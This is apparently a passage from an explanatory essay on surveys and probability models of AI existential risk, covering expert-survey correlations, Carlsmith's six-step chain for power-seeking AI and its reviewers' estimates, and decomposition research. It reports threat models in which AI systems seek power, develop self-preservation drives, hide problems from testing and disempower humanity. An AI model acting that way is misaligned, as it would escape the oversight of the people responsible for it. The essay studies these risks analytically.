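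| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so either answer accounts for about 6% of the variance in the other. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Predicting each estimate from the respondent's AGI date with the best straight line would still leave a typical error of about 23 points.

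With so few respondents, even −0.25 is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the data are compatible with no relationship or with one in which the date accounts for almost a quarter of the variance.

The wording of the risk question may have hidden some of the relationship. It combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and one respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment quite likely and perhaps not bad. The question also set a deadline of 2100, and all 59 people expected AGI by 2045 at the latest, so almost nobody could give a low risk just because AGI might miss the deadline. If the deadline had been 2035, as it might have been in a question about Leila and Jonas, the deadline alone would have tied high risk to early AGI dates.

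Timelines were more closely related to what people wanted to fund. The survey asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each danger. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The average answer was −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2, which looks like indifference and hides the split.

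These answers aren't a clear measure of tractability either. A commenter suspected that some people had voted for more resources for everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to cut something. One respondent reported answering based on which areas seemed most neglected. Someone answering that way could rank AI takeover as the greatest danger and still want less money for it. The most popular areas for significantly more resources included advocacy and policy, and only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research as one of their three choices. A donor who saw only the median risk of 25% would probably not have guessed these preferences.

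### How selection can weaken a correlation

The summit's guests are a poor sample of everyone with a view on AI. People who expect AGI in a century are unlikely to become leaders in this field, and people who worry mainly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and attend other events. One commenter listed five schools of thought about AI risk, and an attendee replied that about two and a half of them were decently represented. Another critic said the organisers had promoted essays in which prominent people argued for more attention to takeovers by humans using AI, and had then surveyed the people who read those essays. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays, and that guests' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent.

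A narrow sample can make a strong relationship look weak. Height helps in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it says much less about who is best. If *r* is the correlation among everyone and the sample has only a fraction *u* of the usual spread in one of the answers, the correlation in the sample will be about

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the correlation between predicted AGI dates and risk were −0.6 among everyone with an informed opinion, and the summit's guests had a third of the usual spread in dates, the correlation among the guests would be about −0.24, nearly the figure in the summit survey. This calculation assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere. A third is plausible because the middle half of the guests' dates spanned five years, while the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023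 disagreed by many decades, although that survey used a different definition.

Who joins the field could weaken the correlation further. Someone might take up safety work because AGI seems close, even if the risk seems modest, or because the risk seems enormous, even if AGI seems distant. People who think AGI is both distant and safe stay away, so the field lacks the people who would most clearly show that late dates and low risk go together.

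Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. Shared essays and events may tie the guests' answers together more closely than the arguments require. The formula shows only that a correlation of −0.25 among 59 leaders is compatible with a much stronger one in other groups. Measuring the correlation in a broader group requires surveying that group.

### Two camps among 111 experts

A broader group did appear to divide along a line. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about a tenth replied. Of those who gave their occupation, two-thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from 42 interviews with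 AI experts, choosing the most common objections to worrying about AI.

He concluded that experts have two distinct worldviews. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

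The statements that divided the experts most are in the table, with the average rating from each profession.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
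| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers differ from everyone else on every row, but there are very few of them. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them responded. Most had come through one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also supported the survey.

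The two worldviews come from a diagram that connects two statements if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25. That minimum is the same size as the correlation among the summit's guests, which looked weak enough to suggest that the beliefs were nearly separate. Some connections in the diagram are stronger, but Severin Field chose its statements because they had the strongest correlations in his data, so the pattern looks neater than it would across the full set of answers.

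A diagram of this kind also groups statements, and gives little evidence about whether people fall into groups. The same connections would appear if experts were spread along a range from one outlook to the other, with most of them in the middle. Three of the five statements in the table have overall averages within 0.15 of the midpoint. Those averages could come from two opposed camps of similar size or from many undecided people, but the standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.3 are too small for most experts to be at the two extremes.

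Among respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both, combining views from the two camps. That is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the risk is 1% when others say 30%. One respondent wrote that the biggest misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI and "not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This person may be very worried about AI while agreeing that AIs will remain tools.

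Some of the statements are also double-barrelled. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a date with a judgment about when to start worrying, so someone who expects AGI in three years and someone who expects it in forty but wants to prepare now should both disagree. Only 17% agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", which Severin Field counts as strong consensus. But someone who thinks safety work slows progress and is worth the delay would also have to disagree.

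The survey's question about timing was when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". It had no questions about when AGI will arrive or how fast takeoff will be. Experts who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and those who wanted it never built gave 1.8. This is good evidence that beliefs about control are correlated with preferences about speed, as one would expect, since people who think AI is easy to turn off have less reason to delay it. It doesn't show whether those people also expect AGI sooner.

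Severin Field found another sign that experts' worldviews are stable. Midway through the survey, each expert read a short passage, either a warning about AI or an ordinary news article about blocking its misuse. Their ratings barely changed after either passage. This is consistent with the idea that their beliefs support one another, but a few minutes of reading might not change isolated beliefs either, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

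### When people agree on slowing down

Questions about policy often get more agreement than questions about risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. A government can use this result to judge whether researchers would support such a policy. The result is also evidence that concern extends well beyond safety campaigners.

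The majority for "slowing or stopping" is much less useful for working out what the researchers believe. One might want to slow down because they think AGI is two years away and nobody is ready. Another might think AGI is distant but that the race between companies is already making products unsafe, and a third might be worried about jobs. "Slowing or stopping" also covers very different policies. A researcher who would be satisfied with a few extra months of testing counts towards the same majority as one who agrees with Yudkowsky that people should stop until they have made themselves more intelligent. If a government proposed either policy, part of the majority might oppose it.

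### How much one dimension could capture

A general version of the earlier calculation shows how closely beliefs have to move together for one line to represent them. Suppose a survey measures *k* beliefs, scored so that higher always means more worrying, and rescales each to have a variance of 1. The total variance is then *k*. If every pair of beliefs has the same correlation *ρ*, the variance along the line that weights them equally is 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. The share of the total that the line captures is therefore

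(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*

With four beliefs, the share is 44% at *ρ* = 0.25 and 85% at *ρ* = 0.8. Unrelated beliefs already give 25%, so a share of 44% reflects only a weak correlation.

A listener needs to be able to guess a particular belief from someone's position. At *ρ* = 0.25, knowing the position reduces the typical error by only a quarter. If people's scores for alignment difficulty usually differ from the average by 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a listener who knows the position will still typically be off by about 1.9 points. At *ρ* = 0.8, the error falls to about 1 point, which would be good enough for most conversations.

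If the correlations are unequal, the formula still gives the share of variance captured by an equally weighted line, provided *ρ* is the average over all the pairs. But a second line can then add a lot. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 between timelines and takeoff speed, 0.7 between alignment difficulty and tractability, and 0.1 for every other pair. The average is 0.3, so a single line captures 47.5% of the variance. Two lines, one for when and how fast AI advances and one for how well people can control it, capture 85%. In that case, a dinner host could get most of the information by asking two questions instead of four.

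The −0.25 from the summit is the correlation between timelines and overall risk, which depends on all four beliefs but isn't one of them. It is weak evidence of how timelines relate to takeoff speed or alignment difficulty, so it would be a mistake to put it into this formula and conclude that a line captures 44% of people's beliefs. Severin Field's correlations have a similar limitation, since most of the beliefs in his diagram are about whether people can control AI and how worried they should be.

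### The survey that is missing

No published survey seems to report all six correlations among the four beliefs for the same people. The correlation between beliefs about takeoff speed and tractability is especially unclear. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff might think that preparation is urgent and valuable, or that nothing people do beforehand will matter. Arguments alone can't establish which reaction is more common, so both the sign and the size of the correlation are unknown.

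Interviews cover more ground, but *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) can't be used to calculate how often two beliefs occur together. It draws on 17 interviews with people who work on AI safety, and warns that when it reports that some of them held a view, the rest did not necessarily disagree, because the subject may not have come up. The interviews were useful for finding out which questions to ask, as they were for Severin Field's survey.

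The answers people gave to AI Views Snapshots are closer to the missing data. One user built a spreadsheet to compare answers and began collecting those that others had posted online. But these respondents are volunteers who like to publish their probabilities. The three-month statement would also create a correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, because it combines the two.

A proper survey would need at least two or three questions about each belief, respondents who think AGI is far away as well as some who think it is close, and separate results for specialists and the public. A sample of 400 could be enough, because the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.25 would then run from about 0.16 to 0.34, which would rule out the high correlations that a single line requires.

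### Lessons from left and right

Political scientists have had this argument about the much older line from left-wing to right-wing, which also combines separate beliefs about taxes, immigration, religion and much else. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) compared American congressional candidates with ordinary citizens in 1958. Across four domestic issues, such as federal housing and aid to education, the average correlation between opinions on two issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. The formula implies that a single line would capture about 65% of the variance among candidates and 42% among the public. These percentages are only a rough guide, because Converse used a type of correlation that tends to give higher values than the usual one.

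A single dimension fits politicians' votes even better. Poole and Rosenthal, who mapped US congressional voting records going back to 1789, found that one dimension predicts well over 80% of individual votes and a second usually adds only a few percentage points. Some of this success comes from lopsided votes, which are easy to predict. More comes from party discipline, because members of Congress often vote with their party on issues that have no logical connection.

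The public is harder to place on a single left-right scale. Treier and Hillygus (2009), in *The Nature of Political Ideology in the Contemporary Electorate*, found that describing Americans' opinions takes at least two dimensions, one economic and one social. Many people who called themselves moderates were liberal on one and conservative on the other. They resemble Nora and Karim, who both got 5 for opposite reasons. Fowler and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, partly defend the single scale. They found that many Americans who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers do have centrist views, although others have combinations of views that no single dimension describes.

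People may also choose a label for reasons other than their opinions when placing themselves on a scale. Ellis and Stimson (2012), in *Ideology in America*, found that many Americans who call themselves conservative support higher government spending on most of the programmes they are asked about. They like the word and what they associate with it. Someone could likewise place himself near LeCun because he likes technology and dislikes alarmism, and still think that alignment is unsolved and AGI is five years away.

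Whether two beliefs correlate positively or negatively can also vary from place to place. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019) examined surveys from 99 countries and found that culturally conservative people leaned left on economics more often than right. Americans tend to think that cultural and economic conservatism belong together because their parties combine them. The assumption that people who expect AGI soon also expect disaster could similarly reflect local experience, since the two beliefs may go together more often among the readers of one online forum than among engineers in Seoul or Bangalore.

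In politics, specialists' opinions fit a single line better than the public's do. The summit's guests, who work on AI risk, do not clearly follow this pattern, because the dates and risks they gave were only weakly related. Selection may explain that. But AI specialists also have no party that rewards them for agreeing on everything, which is what does most to align politicians' opinions. LeCun can expect human-level AI within a decade and dismiss the danger without losing a party's support. Beliefs about AI may line up more closely if political parties take opposing positions on it, because voters and politicians would then have a reason to adopt a whole set of beliefs at once.

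## Building the risk estimate from conditional steps

Four separate answers tell a dinner host more than one position on a line, but they don't add up to an estimate of the risk. A forecaster who also wants an estimate can describe the catastrophe as a chain of events, judge how likely each event is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. For three events,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*)

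where the vertical bar means "given". Leila's 20% was a chain of two, the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of extinction if AGI arrives. If there are several ways to reach the catastrophe, the chain becomes a tree. The forecaster multiplies along each branch and then adds up the branches.

Some people build their estimate from conditional steps because they hope the result will be more accurate than a p(doom) they state directly. Others mainly want to see which step they disagree about, and a chain can be useful for that even if nobody should trust its final estimate.

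### Carlsmith's chain

The best-known chain is about AI systems that take power from people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates how likely this is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. His chain concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

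| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Flawed systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
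| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for his numbers, so a reader can reject one and keep the rest. He leaves a 20% chance that incentives to build systems that plan are weak, because collections of specialised tools might do most tasks without them. He expects fully aligned AI to be very difficult to build, but he puts step 3 at only 40% because the AI only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the AI successfully hides them.

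His doubts about the later steps mostly concern how people would respond. He expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar one, so step 4 happens only if people react inadequately. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale would still be far less severe than humanity losing control of the world.

Timelines have their own step in this chain, and alignment difficulty is mostly in step 3. Takeoff speed has no step of its own, but it affects steps 4 and 5 because people have less time to correct mistakes if AI improves suddenly. Anyone who changes their mind about takeoff therefore has to revise at least two numbers. Tractability has no step either, but the chain can help to estimate it. If a research programme cut step 3 from 40% to 20%, the total would halve to 2.6%. Halving any other step would have the same effect,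 so a donor using this chain would look for the step cheapest to halve.

Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the total. His lowest and highest plausible inputs gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the six steps.

By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. The note he added to the report gives only this new total, but he must have become more pessimistic about something besides timelines. If he had become certain of step 1 and changed nothing else, the total would have been 7.9%, and adding two percentage points for other scenarios would still have left it just below 10%. Anyone who thinks recent progress in AI has already settled step 1 would likewise get about 8% using his other numbers from 2021.

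Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This figure has no deadline and isn't limited to the six steps, so it doesn't show whether he had become more worried since 2022.

### Reviewers who reached the same total

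Open Philanthropy asked a dozen reviewers for their own probabilities. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' row shows their median estimates from May 2023.

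| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
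| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Wallace and the software engineer are real counterparts to Leila and Jonas. Both gave a total of 2%, but Wallace thought nobody was likely to build such systems by 2070, while the engineer was 90% sure that somebody could. The engineer was optimistic because of an expectation that warnings and feedback would prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Wallace thought such a failure was almost certain if the earlier steps happened. If a company built one of these systems tomorrow and neither reviewer changed any other answer, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

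Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and two steps account for almost all of the difference. If he accepted Carlsmith's 40% for both step 3 and step 5 and kept his other answers, his total would be 0.7%. He thought step 1 more likely than Carlsmith did, so long timelines don't explain his low total. His main doubt was whether instrumental convergence would lead AIs to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea and that none of its leading defenders has established one.

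The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. Their medians give a 42% chance of getting through step 3, twice his figure, but they thought the remaining steps were about fifty times less likely than he did. Their total was 1% and his was 5%, mainly because they expected people to stop the damage before it became permanent. Someone who knew only the totals might have wrongly guessed that the superforecasters expected slower progress or easier alignment.

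Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the total they stated. Part of the gap may arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Suppose three forecasters assign two steps probabilities of 20% and 80%, 80% and 20%, and 30% and 30%. The median for each step is 30%, which gives a product of 9%, but the forecasters' own totals are 16%, 16% and 9%, with a median of 16%. The medians for each step may also describe a combination of beliefs that nobody in the group holds.

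That can't explain Kokotajlo's answers, because he is one person. His six numbers multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave as his overall estimate. He worried that breaking an outcome into stages makes it look less likely than it is, so he evidently didn't treat the product as his final answer.

### More than one path to disaster

Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes that bypass one of his steps. Two economists have proposed a shorter scheme with two paths to disaster. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities:

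- *p*₁: transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- *p*₂: it takes over the most important decisions, if it arrives.
- *p*₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, if it takes over.
- *p*₄: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change or hidden flaws appear.

Disaster follows from bad goals at the start or from good goals that later go wrong, so their formula adds the two paths:

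p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

This equals *p*₁*p*₂[1 − (1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)]. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the two alignment problems causes a disaster after a takeover.

The economists illustrate the formula with inputs they chose to match well-known people's p(doom) values. For Kokotajlo, whose published figure is 70%, they use 0.95, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.73. Multiplying all four inputs, as if every event had to happen, would give only 49%. The other rows in their table also fit the formula.

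| Person whose p(doom) the row should match | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Formula | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | 49% |
| Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 15% |
| Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |

The second path also changes what people should expect from alignment research. In a plain chain, solving any one problem completely would remove the risk. Here, reducing *p*₃ from 0.8 to zero in Kokotajlo's row would lower the total only from 73% to 61%, because an AI with good goals at the start could still go wrong later. Halving the chance of a takeover instead would lower the total to 36%.

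Growiec and Prettner say that the inputs are their own illustrations and that readers should not attribute them to the people named. Many other inputs would produce the same totals, so the table is not evidence of what those people believe about each step.

The economists also write that they know of nobody who has asked experts for these four probabilities. Carlsmith's reviewers answered similar questions about arrival, alignment and disempowerment. But Kokotajlo's answers can't simply replace the invented ones, because Carlsmith's chain has no separate step for goals that go wrong later.

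### The AI Safety Camp tree

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects, has put a larger tree on a website where visitors can enter their own probabilities. In *We made a map of the doom debate*, Herrington explains the design he and his colleagues produced in 2026. Users say how likely each kind of world is at each branching point, and how likely the disaster would be in the kind of world at the end of each branch. They can also choose the disaster, such as human extinction or the release of a bioweapon, and the number of years within which it must happen.

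The basic tree has four branching points:

1. Does AI make the disaster more likely?
2. If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI or from several?
3. If it comes from a single AI, does that AI have an internal model of the danger it is causing?
4. If it has such a model, does it expect the disaster to occur?

Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that AI makes the disaster more likely and that, if it does, the danger is equally likely to come from one AI or from several. The user gives the disaster a 20% chance if the danger comes from one AI, 10% if it comes from several and 1% if AI doesn't add to the danger. The total risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%, or 9.4%.

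The site's sensitivity tool calculates how much a small change in each number would change the total. In this example, a ten-point increase in the risk from a single AI would add three percentage points to the total, while a ten-point increase in the chance that AI makes the disaster more likely would add only 1.4. If reading were equally likely to change either number, the user would therefore do better to read about the dangers of a single powerful AI. A separate tool uses the user's ranges to show where reducing uncertainty would narrow the final range most.

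Another tool compares two people's answers one number at a time. In Herrington's example, person A thinks the chance of catastrophe in a world with several dangerous AIs is 10%, and person B thinks it is 15%. If A adopted B's figure, A's total would move 2.2 percentage points towards B's. If B adopted A's figure, B's total would move 2.4 points towards A's. The effects differ because A thinks the chance of such a world is 44%, while B thinks it is 48%.

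Agreeing on one number can also widen the gap between two people's totals. If A is more pessimistic than B about everything except accidents, and B persuades A to worry more about accidents, their overall estimates will differ by more. Someone who saw only the totals would think the conversation had gone badly, even though A and B now agree about more.

Visitors can also load worldviews that an AI generated for prominent people from their public statements. Herrington notes that those people have not endorsed them. A visitor who compared their own tree with one of these would be comparing it with an AI's guess about that person's views. Person-anchored scales have the same problem when people only half remember what the named person believes.

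Commenters' main objection was that the tree leaves out the beliefs they care about most. One wanted it to include takeoff speed, the chance that current alignment techniques will work, and the chance that governments will take the danger seriously. Another said their estimate depended mainly on alignment difficulty and whether governments would agree to a strong ban. Both thought the branches about what an AI knows or expects were of little use. Herrington replied that "AI" also covers simple systems, such as a missile detector that a nuclear power trusts to order retaliation, and that these seem very different from a machine that understands what it is doing.

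The commenters have the better case if the purpose is to explain real disagreements. A user who learns that alignment is harder than they thought has to reconsider every branch that involves a capable AI, and the finished tree won't show that one belief caused all the changes. But Herrington's team wanted a structure that people with any worldview could accept, and he thinks this inevitably means some branches will be essential to some users and meaningless to others.

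### When multiplication makes the risk look too small

If each of six steps has a conditional probability of 80%, the combined probability is 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%. A forecaster who is slightly too reluctant to give high probabilities can therefore halve the final estimate without giving an unreasonable answer to any question.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015, but he thinks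 Silver probably judged the later stages without imagining how much he would have learned about Trump from the earlier ones.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose four things have to go wrong, and the world is equally likely to be badly or well prepared for AI. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong in a badly prepared world and a 30% chance in a well prepared one. Before anything happens, each has a 60% chance of going wrong. But each failure is evidence that the world is badly prepared, so the next one becomes more likely.

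| Step | Ignoring the earlier steps | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 88% |
| Total | 13% | 33% |

A person who treats the steps as independent gets a total less than half what it should be. Even people who know the rule may make this mistake. Yudkowsky thinks people adjust their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen, and few people would think to estimate step 4 as high as 88%.

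Ignoring the dependence between steps can also make the estimate too high. If a trillion-dollar accident would frighten governments into shutting down dangerous systems, people who ignored this when judging the next step would overestimate the chance of disempowerment. Several of Carlsmith's more optimistic reviewers had this kind of response in mind.

Yudkowsky also complains that people often list only one way of reaching an outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that his own chain does this, and he calls its total a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in step 2.

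In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure much too low. He thought survival, not catastrophe, was the outcome that needed many things to go right. If an outcome requires six steps and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 26% when the outcome is catastrophe and 74% when it is survival. A chain for survival has the opposite weakness, because anyone who wants a frightening number can keep adding things that have to go right.

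Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any set of events, so several people who replied to Yudkowsky objected to the name "multiple stage fallacy." One said the name lets critics dismiss an estimate for having stages, without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky had done something like this to Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman accepts that Yudkowsky describes a real way to get predictions wrong. A commenter who read this reply thought Kaufman had not made the mistakes himself.

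Another commenter doubted Kaufman's numbers, which implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and stay frozen. The commenter argued that if this happened anyway, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that somebody would develop a way to revive people. This criticism is more useful than naming a fallacy because Kaufman could answer it by changing a particular number.

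Carlsmith checked whether the number of steps in his argument affected his estimate. He reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not think this proved much, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would be to give the long and short versions to different people who had seen neither.

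### When splitting makes the risk look too large

Longer chains tend to lower an estimate, but more branches tend to raise it. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. In their model, the judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

*s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

where *s* is the support, or strength of evidence, that comes to mind for each description. If a description is split into specific cases, the cases together usually have more support than the original, because the details remind people of possibilities they had overlooked.

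In one experiment, students estimated the share of US deaths due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might give 4% to each of five specific ways it could happen, for a total of 20%. This may have happened to Herrington's team. While building their tree, they noticed that they had barely considered disasters in which a powerful and otherwise aligned AI makes a mistake, and they now think such disasters are significantly more likely than they did before. They may have found a real gap in their thinking, or adding the branch may have made these disasters vivid enough to seem more likely than they are.

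Leaving branches out creates the reverse problem. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be responsible. People who saw the full diagram gave about 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without three of the main causes. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it was only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

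Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for other scenarios is a guess of this kind. The experiment gives some reason to think it is too small, though car trouble is much more familiar than an AI takeover, so the result may not apply.

### Whether steps make estimates more accurate

Researchers have tested decomposition mostly on questions with known answers. In Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon's *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), 151 people answered either a direct question or one broken into parts. Decomposition improved accuracy, especially when people knew little about the subject.

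In later experiments, the benefit depended on the kind of quantity. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave ten problems to 280 people. Six of the answers were in the millions or higher, and decomposition helped with five of these. When people directly estimated the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, they were typically wrong by a factor of 93. The typical error was less than a factor of two when they estimated parts of the problem and the parts were multiplied.

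Decomposition usually made estimates of the four smaller quantities worse. People who directly estimated how many Argentines moved to the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of five, while those who estimated it in parts were typically wrong by a factor of 47. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so splitting the question only gave them more chances to be wrong.

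MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition is suitable when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. AI risk is clearly hard to estimate as a whole, but its parts may not be easier. Carlsmith found step 3, the relative difficulty of building a safe enough AI, much harder to think about than whether full alignment would be difficult.

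The condition about errors is probably the most serious obstacle. Someone who is too pessimistic about controlling AI will tend to be too pessimistic about several steps. If each of six probabilities is too high by a fifth, their product will be about three times too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of this research, also warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

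The number problems are an imperfect guide because a probability can't exceed 1. The method might help someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, since people have poor intuitions about very small numbers as well as very large ones. There is less reason to expect it to help someone choosing between 10% and 20%.

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) got more encouraging results in an experiment with probabilities, reported in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. They asked graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions. For some, the students gave a probability directly. For others, the students considered a related event and gave one probability assuming it was true and another assuming it was false, and the researchers combined the two. The combined answers were more accurate and changed less when students retook the questionnaire.

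This method resembles one branching point of the AI Safety Camp tree more than it resembles Carlsmith's chain. It uses a weighted average,

P(*A*) = P(*B*) × P(*A* | *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*A* | not *B*)

and averaging can cancel random errors. If *B* is 50% likely and each conditional answer has an independent random error of about 10 percentage points, the combined answer has an error of about 7 points, as long as the person's estimate of P(*B*) is accurate. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a general expression for the random error in such estimates, so that researchers can work out when the extra questions are worthwhile. Cancelling random error does nothing about a shared bias, though. If a person's conditional answers are both 10 points too high, the average will be too.

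Breaking a problem into parts also doesn't seem to make people more realistic about their uncertainty. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, programming students estimated how long projects would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of the students' estimated ranges. Estimating each subtask separately did not help, but a procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits did. The ranges people enter on the AI Safety Camp site are probably too narrow as well. One of the site's modes also treats errors in different branches as unrelated, which would narrow the final range further.

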